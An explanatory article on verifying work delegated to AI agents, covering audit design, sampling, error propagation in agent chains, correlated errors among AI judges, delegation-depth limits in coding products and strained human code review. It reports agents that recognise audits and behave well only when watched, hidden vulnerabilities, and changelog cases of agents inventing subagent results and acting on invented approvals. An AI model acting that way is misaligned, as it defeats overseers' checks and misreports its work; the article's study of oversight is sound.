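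Suppose a delegate makes ten deliveries, the principal can audit only one, and the penalty for cheating equals the gain. With *n* deliveries left, von Stengel's formula gives an audit probability of 1/(*n* + 1), which starts at 1/11 and rises to 1/3 when two are left. If the principal still hasn't used the audit, it checks the last delivery. On average, about four deliveries come after the audit, and the delegate can cheat on all of them. The principal could prevent this by hiding whether it has used the audit, or by deciding at random whether to audit each delivery, though the number of audits would then vary.

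### What counts as a penalty for an AI agent?

Agarwal and colleagues treat a training update as the penalty for bad work. When an audit finds such work, the update makes the model less likely to produce it again, even if the model has no information about the update. Deterrence in this sense takes many rounds of training and has no effect on a model that is no longer being trained.

Agarwal and colleagues tested this with two copies of a small coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. One wrote a program or declined to answer, and the other could submit a test meant to expose a bug. A third program adjusted both models' rewards during training. The share of tasks on which the first model gave a wrong program fell from 62% to 29%, but stayed near 60% when rewards were fixed. On a separate set of 400 tasks, the model trained with adjusted rewards gave a wrong program 57% of the time, compared with 84%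 for a model trained with a simple fixed reward. It also solved fewer tasks, because it declined more often. Each result comes from a single training run, so this is early evidence that audits can shape a model's behaviour.

Telling a model about a penalty may also have some effect. Zhang and colleagues gave five language models a choice of reports, each labelled with its expected payoff. The models almost always chose the most profitable report, whether or not it was truthful. When they had to work out the payoffs from a description of the audit rule, they adapted much less. A principal therefore can't assume a model will respond to an audit policy as a rational agent would.

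Reputation and escrow can impose losses on the company that runs the agent. If the company earns 1 unit per task and expects 90 more tasks from the same principal, being dropped costs it 90 units, the same penalty as in the example above. Reputation fails as a deterrent if the company can return under a new name, because it then loses only what a new identity costs. With escrow, the company deposits the 90 units in advance and forfeits them if an audit exposes cheating. The deposit works even for a single job, but it ties up money, and someone has to settle disputes about what the audit found. Both arrangements give the company a reason to retrain or replace a bad agent, but they don't directly deter an agent whose aims differ from the company's.

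### Where sampling fails

Sampling is poorly suited to rare faults that do great harm. Ruling out an error rate above 1 in 100,000 requires checking about 300,000 items and finding no errors. If exactly one of 10,000 programs contains a hidden vulnerability, a principal has to check 9,500 of them to have a 95% chance of including it in the sample. Penalties may not prevent deliberate attacks either. An agent that gains a million units from one successful attack and can lose only 90 if caught will attack unless the chance of detection exceeds 99.99%.

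Auditors deal with this by separating out the items that matter most. The PCAOB tells them to examine individually any item for which they would not accept sampling risk, and to sample only the rest. IAASA gives an example in which 20% of the items make up 90% of an account's value. A principal could likewise check every large payment and every change to a security system, then sample routine work. But this works only if the principal can recognise dangerous items in advance, and a delegate can hide a vulnerability in routine code.

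A sample also misleads if the delegate behaves well only when someone is watching, like the employees in Calvo and Wellisz's model. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) notes that an agent that knows it will face an audit has no incentive to misreport. Suppose an agent puts faults in 5% of its work but recognises nine out of ten audits and behaves well during them. The principal will see a fault rate of only 0.5%, and must check 598 items instead of 59 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one fault.

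The best defence is to choose the sample at random after the delegate has delivered the work and can no longer change it. The spot checks in Chen and colleagues' protocol follow this principle. Predictable choices are risky, and IAASA warns auditors who check every fiftieth item to make sure the interval doesn't match a pattern in the data. Choosing the sample afterwards doesn't help when the work itself does the damage, as when an agent sends money to the wrong account.

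A sample can't be more reliable than the person or program that judges it. The PCAOB warns that an auditor can examine every item and still miss an error. If a checker catches a share *q* of faults, the principal has to replace *e* in the formula with *q* × *e*. A checker that catches half of the faults needs 119 clean items to rule out a 5% error rate, and one that catches 9%, as Huang and colleagues estimated for their clinician, needs 665. If the faults lie in a shared blind spot, *q* is zero and no sample is large enough.

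A checker can also reject correct items. If it does so 1% of the time, it will reject at least one item in 45% of flawless samples of 59, and in 95% of flawless samples of 299. The principal can reduce these errors by sending rejected items to a more reliable checker, which would review only about three of every 299. This second check can't catch faulty items that the first checker accepted.

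## Where in a chain of agents should the checks go?

An end check examines only the finished result of a chain, so it can catch only faults that are still visible there. A hand-off check, done each time work passes from one agent to another, can catch a fault before other agents build on it, but a long chain needs many such checks.

### How a false figure becomes harder to spot

*The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) traces false figures through a chain of four agents that wrote financial reports. A researcher extracted figures from company filings, an analyst calculated changes and ratios, a writer turned these into prose, and a reviewer checked the text for consistency without seeing the filings. Immediately after the researcher finished, a program altered two or three of its figures for each of 140 questions (346 in total), shifting amounts by 15–40% and percentages by 3–12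 points.

Two checkers then looked for the altered figures in each agent's output. One was GPT-4o, which had no sources and could judge only whether a figure seemed plausible. The other was a simple program that compared the figures with the correct ones.

| Output checked | Found by GPT-4o | Found by comparison | Found by at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
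| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

Suppose the researcher reports a company's costs as $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion. Anyone with the filing can spot the error. The analyst then turns the figure into a growth rate, which a checker can test only by redoing the calculation. The writer turns the growth rate into a story about supply problems. Most of the drop in detection happens in these last two steps.

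The agents ran on GPT-4o mini, which, like GPT-4o, dates from 2024. A newer model, Qwen3.5-397B, found 87% of the altered figures in the researcher's output. It missed 14% of the altered dollar amounts, because a large company's costs can be wrong by 15% and still look normal.

In a second experiment, Singh and Pawar ran the chain on Gemini 2.5 Flash and compared three arrangements. With no checks, 60.7% of the altered figures survived into the final report. The share was 58.4% with a check at the end, and 16.2% when a check at each of the three hand-offs passed corrections to the next agent.

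This comparison favours hand-off checks in two ways. First, the end check could flag errors, but nobody then corrected the report, so the small difference from having no check is probably chance. A principal would normally send a faulty report back. In the first experiment, the comparison program found 67% of the altered figures in the final text, so an end check followed by corrections might have removed many of them.

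Second, the hand-off checks used the correct figures for comparison. A principal who already has those figures has little need for a researcher to find them. Even with this advantage, in about a third of the cases the checks caught, the next agent removed the false figure without replacing it with the correct one.

Singh and Pawar also conclude that nearly 90% of errors escape once they are part of a narrative, because the third hand-off check caught only 10.7%. But that rate appears to be a share of all 346 altered figures. The earlier checks had left only 24.6% of them in the writer's text, so the third check was bound to score low.

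### Why later agents rarely repair the damage

*OrchestraBench* (Chen, Gu and colleagues, 2026) planted errors near the start of arithmetic chains with three to seven stages, run by Claude Sonnet 4.6. A wrong value or a misleading instruction caused errors in an average of 0.93 later stages in the shortest chains and 4.67 in the longest. A broken tool caused no errors in later stages, because the agent did the calculation without it.

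They acknowledge that part of this growth is built into the test, because each stage uses the result of the one before and an uncorrected wrong value must spoil everything after it. A single agent worked through all the stages, so the test involved no messages between agents.

When they retried a stage, the error recurred because the wrong value was still there. When they told the agent to find and correct errors, it recovered in 67% of runs if it also had a trusted copy of the earlier value, but in only 8% without it. The agent could repair the chain mostly because it had something reliable to compare with.

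A long chain can also fail because models handle long contexts badly. *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents* (Noorain, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) separated this from inherited error, using tasks in which each tool call depended on the result of the previous one. The model continued either from its own earlier calls or from correct ones that the researchers had substituted.

Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, made 70% of calls correctly in tasks with a single call. In tasks with six calls, it made 57% correctly when the earlier calls in its history were correct and 18% when it continued from its own work. The longer context therefore explains the fall from 70% to 57%, and inherited errors explain the further fall to 18%. These rates are no guide to current systems. Qwen3.6-27B, for example, made no errors in 298 calls.

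The scoring also makes the models look worse than they were. After one mistake, a model could no longer reach the original right answer, because that answer depended on hidden details of the tools. Noorain and colleagues rescored each call by whether it followed correctly from the value the model had. By this measure, an earlier mistake lowered Llama's rate of correct calls by only about 15%. Llama mostly took the right step from a wrong value, so a hand-off check that tests only whether each step follows from its input would accept those steps.

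Hand-offs can also lose parts of the task itself. Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Decomposition Tax*, ran mathematics problems through short chains of open-weight models with 1 to 24 billion parameters. In a four-stage chain, Gemma 3 12B solved 15% of problems when each later stage saw only the previous stage's output, and 55.5% when every stage also saw the original problem. They then tested chains in which one hand-off lost information and only one stage could see the original problem again. All seven models did better when the stage after the loss saw the problem than when the stage before it did.

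The four studies agree that later agents rarely repair an early fault by themselves, because they no longer have the information needed to recognise it. A hand-off check is therefore most useful just before that information is lost, such as before the analyst replaces a sales figure with a growth rate. Sending the source with the work can also help. If the forecasting agent in the bicycle example forwards its table of past sales with its forecast, the lead agent can still check the figures at the end.

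### How should a principal spread a fixed budget?

Anand and Singh (2026), in *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation*, model a chain in which each agent checks its input before starting work. Let *m* be the probability that the input is faulty, ρ the check's detection rate, and *g* the probability that the agent makes a new error of its own. The probability that its output is faulty is then

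*g* + (1 − *g*)(1 − ρ)*m*

The output becomes the next agent's input, and in a long chain the probability settles at

*m** = *g* / (*g* + ρ − *g*ρ)

Errors level off instead of building up, as in the earlier example where every check covered old faults as well as new ones. If each agent makes a new error 5% of the time and each check catches 90% of faults, the share of faulty results settles at 5.5%. Even perfect checks leave 5%, because an agent can make a mistake after its input has passed the check. The next agent's check would catch that mistake, but no agent follows the last one, so the principal also needs a check on the final result. A final check that catches 90% of faults cuts the share from 5.5% to about 0.6%.

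In the model, an old error is no harder to catch than a new one, but GPT-4o's detection rate in the financial reports fell with every stage. When errors get harder to find at later stages, early checks are more useful than the formula implies.

Anand and Singh also derive a rule for choosing between two checks. If a faulty result costs λ, the more expensive check is worth buying when

extra cost ≤ λ × (1 − *g*) × *m* × (increase in detection rate)

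For example, suppose a faulty result causes a loss of 100 units, 10% of inputs are faulty, and a better check would raise the detection rate from 60% to 90%. With *g* at 5%, the better check is worth up to 2.85 extra units. If only 2% of inputs are faulty, it is worth up to 0.57 extra units.

The same reasoning shows how to divide a fixed amount of checking effort. As an original illustration, suppose faults at three hand-offs would cause expected losses of 10, 1 and 0.1 units. Under the effort curve that Huang and colleagues use, each tenfold cut in one of these losses takes the same effort, and the principal has enough effort for two such cuts. Spreading the effort evenly across the three hand-offs leaves a total expected loss of 2.4 units. The principal can reduce the total to 0.7 units by first cutting the largest loss to 1, then splitting the remaining effort evenly between the two hand-offs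 that now have equal losses and leaving the third unchecked.

A check can also stop working without anyone noticing. Anand and Singh consider a cheap test program that may be broken and a more expensive reviewer who doesn't depend on it. If a fault in the program doesn't also make agents more error-prone, the principal should use the program until there is strong enough evidence that it is broken, then switch to the reviewer, or stop checking if the reviewer would cost more than the errors. These results come from mathematics and simulation and assume that agents err independently.

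The model leaves out false rejections, which can cancel the benefit of hand-off checks. Elina tested a rule-based checker built by Elina's own company in six simulated workflows of 6 to 15 agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5. The checker stopped work 94 times, and 35 of these were false alarms. If false alarms count as failed work, four of the six workflows did worse with checks than without. The false alarms came from faulty rules, which Elina has since corrected. When the checker stopped faulty work early, it cut the cost of running the models by 17–53% because later agents never started.

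### A million steps without an error

Long chains can be reliable. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes an LLM system that completed 1,048,575 steps without a mistake, though each step depended on the one before. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes just over a million moves.

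Each agent handled one move and ran GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025. It received the general strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returned the next move and the resulting position. For each move, a program collected answers from separate agents until one answer was *k* votes ahead of every other, then passed the position from that answer to the next agents.

If each agent is right with probability *p* and all wrong agents give the same wrong answer, the right answer wins with probability

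1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*)

Suppose *p* is 0.99. With *k* = 3, the vote goes wrong about once in 970,000 steps, so the whole task succeeds about a third of the time. Raising *k* to 4 reduces this to about once in 96 million steps, and the task succeeds 99% of the time. GPT-4.1 mini made only about one error in 1,000 steps, so *k* = 3 was enough.

The lead required grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, *s*, so the total number of attempts grows in proportion to *s* × ln *s*. At *p* = 0.99, a 90% chance of success requires *k* = 4 for a million steps and *k* = 5 for a billion. Making the task a thousand times longer therefore raises the number of attempts per step by only about a quarter. Voting still takes a lot of computation, since with *k* = 3 every step needs at least three attempts instead of one.

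The method needs tiny steps because an agent that takes *m* steps at once casts a correct vote only if it gets all of them right. In the formula that Meyerson and colleagues derive, giving each agent *m* steps multiplies the cost by about 1/*p*^(*m* − 1). At *p* = 0.99, the multiplier is 2.7 for 100 steps per agent and about 23,000 for 1,000.

Each step also needs a clear answer, because the program counts two votes as the same only if they match exactly. This puzzle is unusually simple to delegate, because the researchers supplied the strategy and a short description of the position contains everything the next agent needs. No agent therefore had to plan or write a specification for another.

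Voting fails when agents are more likely to agree on a particular wrong answer than on the right one. Meyerson and colleagues reduced this risk by discarding badly formatted or unusually long answers, which tended to come from confused agents, but one step still took 18 rounds of voting.

In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) applied the same kind of voting to Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two blocks of pieces swap places. OpenAI's o4-mini solved it 76% of the time with 11 pieces a side, which takes 143 moves, but only 16% of the time with 12, which takes 168. Most steps were easy, but the model got a few wrong more than half the time. If the model has a 40% chance of getting a step right on each try, requiring a three-vote lead lowers the chance of a correct step to 23%, and requiring a larger lead lowers it further.

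When votes disagreed, Pushkin and Abbé had the model work out the next eight moves before choosing one, which raised its success rate with 12 pieces to 56%. The hard steps differed considerably between models, so a vote among different models might avoid some of these failures.

### Do AI checkers miss the same errors?

A second checker helps only if it catches errors that the first one misses. Singh and Pawar gave four models the same 346 altered figures, so their counts can be used to test this. Qwen3.5 missed 45 and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 95. If their mistakes were independent, they would have missed about 12 of the same figures, but they missed the same 30. Across the six pairs of models, joint misses were 1.6 to 2.4 times as common as independence predicts. Adding Gemini to Qwen3.5 would still have reduced the share of missed figures from 13% to 9%, but if their mistakes had been independent,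 the share would have fallen below 4%.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found a similar pattern on a much larger scale. In answers from 71 models to multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. The models are now old, but newer ones also overlap. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied ten AI judges whose errors had an average correlation of 0.21. For *n* judges with an average correlation of *r*, a standard formula gives the equivalent number of independent judges:

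*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Here the panel is equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation, *r*, could never raise that above 1/*r*, or about 4.8. The correlation was stronger among the most capable models. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an even less favourable result, with its nine-model panel equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes and not meaningfully better than its best single judge.

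Models' errors may be even more correlated in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions were correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 typically found among people. Asking three models to forecast bicycle sales would therefore add little to asking one.

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) offers more encouraging evidence. It compared Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 as checkers of agents' work and found that their errors overlapped by an average of only 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on programming tasks. This doesn't prove that the checkers err independently, because the overlap expected by chance depends on how often each one is wrong. If overlap means shared errors as a fraction of all errors, independent checkers would overlap by 16%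 if each were wrong 28% of the time, but by only 5% if each were wrong 10% of the time.

Choosing different models does help. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) found that two review sessions by the same model shared 52–62% of their findings, compared with 37–46% for sessions by different models. Giving the same model a different context made no clear difference. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models on ten sets of questions. They measured the similarity of two models' writing by how well a program could compress their answers together. Even the least similar pairs agreed on wrong answers more often than chance would produce, but the excess was about half that of the most similar pairs.

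A principal can also add a check against sources. *JuryProbe* (2026) describes a system that identifies when a panel of AI judges is likely to approve a false claim together, and sends those approvals to such a check. This takes fewer lookups than checking every claim, and it can catch errors that no judge would recognise by plausibility alone. All of these studies measured ordinary mistakes, not deliberate deception.

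### Who checks the whole result?

Agents may also check less when they work in a team. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) compared single Claude agents with teams in which a manager divided a programming task among eight others, a delegation depth of 1. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They were told to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. No program could meet both goals with the data provided, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

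With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the teams' programs caught sepsis cases at a rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and 1 to 5 points with Sonnet 4.6 and the older Opus 4.1. More capable models did not always have larger gaps. In a second task, recommending news articles while avoiding misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17.

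Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the problem to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves an issue for someone else to handle. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the complete program on real data, to notice that it missed patients, and to try to fix the problem once they noticed it. These three differences statistically accounted for 84% of the safety gap in the sepsis task. In the news task, they consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

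Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when reviewers had instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. A group chat had mixed results. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a document setting out the safety requirements and put one programmer in charge of the whole program's safety, with authority to change any file. This brought the teams back to roughly the level of single agents, except that Opus 4.6 teams remained 8 points behind on the news task. All the models came from Anthropic, so the remedy may work differently with other developers' models.

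The programmer in charge of safety checks the work at the end of the chain and can also correct any problems found, which the end check in Singh and Pawar's experiment could not do. Hand-off checks can't fully replace this role because they cover only the separate pieces.

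## How many levels do working agent systems use?

The clearest evidence comes from programming tools, because their makers publish the limits they set on delegation. These makers call a delegate a subagent and count the agent that the user instructs as depth 0, so their figures are delegation depths.

### Limits in current products

In June 2026, OpenAI's programming agent Codex had a default depth of 1, according to *Subagents*, a page in its documentation. This meant that the main agent could delegate but its delegates could not. OpenAI advised users to keep this setting unless they specifically needed recursive delegation. It warned that at greater depths, a broad instruction to delegate can lead delegates to keep starting more delegates of their own, which uses more tokens, time and local computing resources and makes the system less predictable. By September, OpenAI no longer listed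 a depth setting for Codex, only a cap on how many delegates can be open at once, so the default of 1 may no longer apply.

Anthropic changed the limit on levels of subagents in its programming agent, Claude Code, three times in under seven weeks. Until June 2026, subagents could not create their own. Anthropic (2026) then allowed up to five levels, a cap meant to stop trees of agents from growing out of control. The later changes appear in the product's changelog. On 17 July, Anthropic (2026) limited each session to 200 new subagents "to stop runaway delegation loops". Four days later it returned the default depth to 1 and limited the number of subagents running at once to 20. On 24 July it raised the default depth to 3, and in August it removed the limit of 200. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, the default depth was still 3 in November, and users can change it.

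Of these products with a stated limit, OpenClaw, an open-source agent, allows the most depth by default. In October, its *Nested sub-agents and authentication* gave a default depth of 5, which is also the maximum. OpenAI sets no fixed limit on depth or on the total number of subagents for developers who use its models through its programming interface. It limits only how many subagents are active at once across the whole tree.

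| Product | Default depth | Default limit on numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, June 2026 | 1 | 6 open agent threads |
| Claude Code, November 2026 | 3 | 20 running at once |
| OpenClaw, October 2026 | 5 | 5 active delegates per agent |
| OpenAI's programming interface, November 2026 | No limit | 3 active at once |

A depth limit alone doesn't control the size of a tree. With five active delegates per agent and a depth of 5, OpenClaw's defaults allow up to 3,905 subagents at once. A very large team can also be shallow, so the size of the team behind OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof doesn't show how many levels the team had.

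Agent systems have to limit the number of agents, their running time and the tokens they use, as well as the depth of delegation. In July and August, for example, Anthropic replaced a limit on the total number of subagents with limits on depth and on how many run at once.

None of these makers gives the cost of verification as a reason for its limits. They cite runaway spawning and running costs. OpenAI's concern about predictability comes closest, since a user who can't predict what a tree of agents will do has more to check afterwards.

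### What the products check at each hand-off

The products have only light built-in checks on delegates' results. In OpenClaw, each agent sees reports only from its direct delegates and combines their results before reporting to the agent above. The documentation doesn't require a separate check of those results. Before an agent reads a subagent's final report, Claude Code scans it for text that imitates system messages or mentions permission settings. This scan can flag a report that tries to give the main agent instructions, but it doesn't detect factual errors such as a wrong sales figure.

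Users can add stronger checks. Anthropic suggests a reviewer agent that sends a separate verifier to examine each of its findings, which uses one level of delegation for checking. In one of OpenAI's code examples, two subagents each look up a proposal, and the lead agent looks up one of the proposals itself to check the final comparison. This is a form of sampling, but it covers half the work and would take a lot of computation on a large job.

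Anthropic's changelog also records faults in how Claude handled its subagents' work. In July, Anthropic changed Claude Code so that Claude would wait for a background agent's real results instead of making them up. It also added a notice to automated messages saying that no person had responded, because agents could previously act on invented approvals. Claude Code agents now treat instructions from the agent that launched them as direction for the task, but never as the user's approval. Authority to take a sensitive action therefore doesn't pass down the chain, which resembles the liability firebreaks that Tomašev and colleagues proposed.

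On 19 July, Anthropic stopped Claude from running its verification and code-review routines unless the user asked for them. Five days later, it raised the default delegation depth from 1 to 3, so it evidently did not make deeper delegation depend on more automatic checking. But it gave no reason for either change, and it released a more capable model, Claude Opus 5, on the same day it raised the depth.

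### How many findings survive each level?

If checking doesn't explain why agent systems are shallow, loss of information might. The researcher He, whose estimate of how often agents understand a brief appeared in the chain model, calculates how much of what a tree of agents discovers reaches the agent at the top.

Suppose a task involves *N* findings, such as facts on different web pages. An agent that receives *b* items passes on each one with probability

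*r*(*b*) = *C* × *b*^(−δ)

Here *C* is the chance that an agent passes on an item that arrives alone, and δ measures how quickly that chance falls as the agent divides its attention among more items. He counts a single agent that reads everything as one tier, so *k* tiers correspond to a delegation depth of *k* − 1.

If every agent has the same fan-out, *b*^*k* = *N*, and each finding has to survive *k* summaries. The expected number that reach the final answer, which He calls the yield, is

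*N* × *r*(*b*)^*k* = *C*^*k* × *N*^(1 − δ)

The second factor doesn't depend on *k*. Each agent in a deeper tree has less to read and loses less to crowding, but across all the levels the losses combine to exactly what a single agent would lose. Extra levels therefore can't increase the yield, and they reduce it whenever *C* is below 1. If *r*(*b*) = 1/*b*, each agent passes on one item on average, and the whole tree delivers one finding however many agents it contains.

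Delegates can also misunderstand their briefs. If a delegate understands its brief with probability μ, a tree of *k* tiers has *k* − 1 levels at which this can go wrong, so

yield = *C*^*k* × μ^(*k* − 1) × *N*^(1 − δ)

He estimated δ from 600 records of a research agent that searched the web and then chose which pages to open. For each of 98,768 pages, he compared whether the agent ever used the page with how many others it had already found when the page appeared. Pages that appear late have fewer chances of being opened, so he compared only pages with similar numbers of chances left. Among pages with 6 to 12 chances left, the agent used 11.5% of those that appeared when it had found 5 to 15 pages, and 3.0% of those that appeared when it had found more than 250. Across all the groups, δ was 0.34, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.30 to 0.38. When he counted only pages that the agent cited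 in its final answer, δ was 0.40.

To measure *C*, He looked at what the agent wrote immediately after each search. A result counted as carried forward if the agent mentioned its address or distinctive words from its title. In 550 searches that returned exactly one result, the agent carried it forward 57.1% of the time, so *C* is 0.571.

The estimate of μ comes from a different source, a public collection of multi-agent runs in which researchers had marked the failures. He counted the briefs in 1,012 runs and fitted the formula

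chance of a misunderstanding = 1 − (1 − α) × μ^*h*

where *h* is the number of briefs and α is the baseline failure rate of the software framework that ran the agents. This gave μ = 0.939, or about one misunderstood brief in sixteen. The evidence comes mostly from one framework, because in most of the others the number of briefs hardly varied.

Together, these estimates mean that each additional level keeps 0.571 × 0.939, or 53.6%, of the findings. A tree of depth 1 delivers about 54% of what a single agent would, one of depth 2 about 29% and one of depth 3 about 15%. An agent that passes its whole task to a single delegate loses the same 46% without dividing the work. Anthropic found this kind of over-delegation common enough that it changed Claude Code in July to make subagents less likely to do it.

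### Does the model overstate the loss?

An agent that ignores a search result may have judged correctly that the result was useless. He acknowledges that such results lower *C* but can't say how many there were. If only 60% of the single results were useful, and the agent carried forward only useful ones, then the 57% it carried forward would be 95% of the useful results. With *C* at 0.95, a tree of depth 1 would deliver 89% of what one agent does, and a tree of depth 2 would deliver 80%.

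He's measurement also doesn't involve a hand-off. A search result that the agent doesn't mention in its next message stays in its context, and the agent may use it later. If a delegate leaves a finding out of its report, the principal usually can't see it, so the loss at a real hand-off could be larger. It could also be smaller, because a delegate writes its report to pass on what it found, while the research agent was only deciding what to do next.

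In the relay experiment described in the first section, a strong model lost almost nothing over six hand-offs, whereas with *C* at 0.571, only 3.5% of the information would survive six summaries. Relaying a given text is easier than choosing what matters in a large set of search results, so the loss in ordinary delegation is probably between the two. That range is too wide to determine a safe depth.

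### Does depth protect the lead agent from errors?

He argues that depth has a different benefit. The lead agent's context lasts for the whole task, and removing an item from it takes a lot of computation because the system has to reprocess everything after it, so false items tend to stay. A delegate's context disappears when the delegate finishes, along with any errors it left out of its report.

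With *k* tiers, the lead agent reads only *N*^(1/*k*) items. If each is wrong with probability ε, the chance that none is wrong is

(1 − ε)^(*N*^(1/*k*))

He multiplies this by the yield to find the best number of tiers. The table shows the results for 10,000 findings with a 2% error rate.

| Tiers | Delegation depth | Findings that reach the answer | Items the lead agent reads | Chance that none is wrong | Yield × chance |
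|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 249 | 10,000 | Almost 0% | Almost 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 134 | 100 | 13% | 18 |
| 3 | 2 | 72 | 22 | 65% | 46 |
| 4 | 3 | 38 | 10 | 82% | 31 |

Three tiers are best here, because a fourth loses more findings than the extra protection is worth. In general, the best *k* is close to the value that satisfies

ε × *N*^(1/*k*) × ln *N* / *k*² = ln(1/(*C*μ))

The left side is the benefit of a little more depth and the right side is its cost. As tasks grow, the best number of tiers rises slowly, from two for 100 findings to five for 100 million. For sessions with a programming agent, He calculates that two tiers are best at the median and three at the 99th percentile. These correspond to delegation depths of 1 and 2. If *C* were really 0.95, the best depth in the table would rise from 2 to 3.

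This part of the model probably exaggerates the benefit of depth. It gives a delegate's summary the same chance of being wrong as a single search result, although the summary may repeat errors from any of the results behind it. In Singh and Pawar's chain of financial agents, most of the altered figures persisted when nobody checked the hand-offs. Delegates protect the lead agent only if they filter out errors, which requires some form of checking. The model also makes the acknowledged simplification of treating one wrong item as a complete failure, when a long report can often still be useful despite a minor mistake.

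Better checking can make a shallower tree preferable. Suppose a check removes 90% of wrong items before the lead agent reads them, reducing ε from 2% to 0.2%. In the example with 10,000 findings, the value in the last column becomes 109 at depth 1 and 69 at depth 2, so the best depth falls from 2 to 1. Checks that help agents understand their briefs or notice missing findings favor deeper trees, because they reduce what each level loses.

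### What sets the depth today?

Most sessions never reach the products' limits on delegation. In a study of 7,244 Claude Code and Codex sessions, the agent delegated in only 7.8% of them, and none of the delegates delegated further. The limits may explain the lack of nesting, since Claude Code didn't allow it before June 2026 and Codex prevented it by default at the time, but they can't explain why more than 90% of sessions involved no delegation.

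Task size is a better explanation. An agent working alone rereads its context at every step, so it reads more tokens per step on a longer task. In He's analysis, the total number of tokens an agent reads grows roughly as the number of steps to the power of 1.39. Splitting the work keeps each context shorter. In He's cost model, a tree of depth 1 can process 10,000 findings with about a sixth of the tokens that a single agent needs, but it loses more of them as they pass up the tree. For the same budget, the tree delivers more findings only when the single agent could process more than 403. The median session involved only 22 tool results in Claude Code and 40 in Codex.

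Depending on the estimates used, the model predicts that delegation is worthwhile in 0.7% to 11.3% of sessions. Agents delegated in 7.8% of sessions, which is within this range, but the range is wide, and the agents don't seem to be calculating whether delegation is worthwhile. When they delegated, they usually did so near the start of a session. After accounting for the number of steps, He found that doubling the material in an agent's context slightly reduced the odds that it would delegate next.

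He's cost model leaves out checking, but checking is simple to add. As an original illustration, suppose the principal has each delegate's work checked, in addition to any check the final result would get anyway. If the added checks don't recover any lost findings, the point at which delegation becomes worthwhile rises with the cost ratio of checking to doing, as follows.

| Cost ratio | Findings above which depth 1 beats a single agent |
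|---|---|
| 0 | 403 |
| 0.1 | About 620 |
| 0.5 | About 2,700 |
| 1 | About 11,000 |

Lowering the cost of checking wouldn't make delegation worthwhile in a typical session, because it isn't worthwhile even when that cost is zero. It could matter a great deal in the largest sessions. At the 99th percentile, sessions had 815 tool results in Claude Code and 2,618 in Codex. Both counts exceed the threshold for delegation at a cost ratio of 0.1 but fall below it at 0.5.

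Task size and running cost therefore explain today's shallow systems better than the cost of checking does. Makers impose most of their limits because they fear runaway spawning. But checking adds little to the cost of these systems partly because they do so little of it. If principals had to check every delegate's work thoroughly, the cost could become the main obstacle to delegating large tasks, especially where checking takes half as much effort as the work.

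## What happens when people are the final check?

The best data on how well human reviewers cope as AI produces more work comes from software development. Programmers normally submit a change as a pull request, which a colleague reviews before it merges into the company's shared code. AI agents now write many of these changes, but people still do most of the reviewing.

### A company that doubled its output

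In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. By then the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-written.

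The company's number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold. The typical pull request also grew from 35 to 61 lines, so each one took more reading.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
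| An AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

These figures imply that the number of pull requests with a human review rose about 2.4-fold, and the number with a written comment about 1.7-fold. Coverage fell because the total number of pull requests grew even faster. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while approvals without a comment roughly doubled. Someone who approves without commenting may have read the code carefully or not at all, so the records don't show how much checking took place.

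The share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change declined slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, developers were also no more likely to follow up with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they point out that these measures miss outages, undiscovered defects and code that is hard to maintain.

### Do reviewers become rubber stamps?

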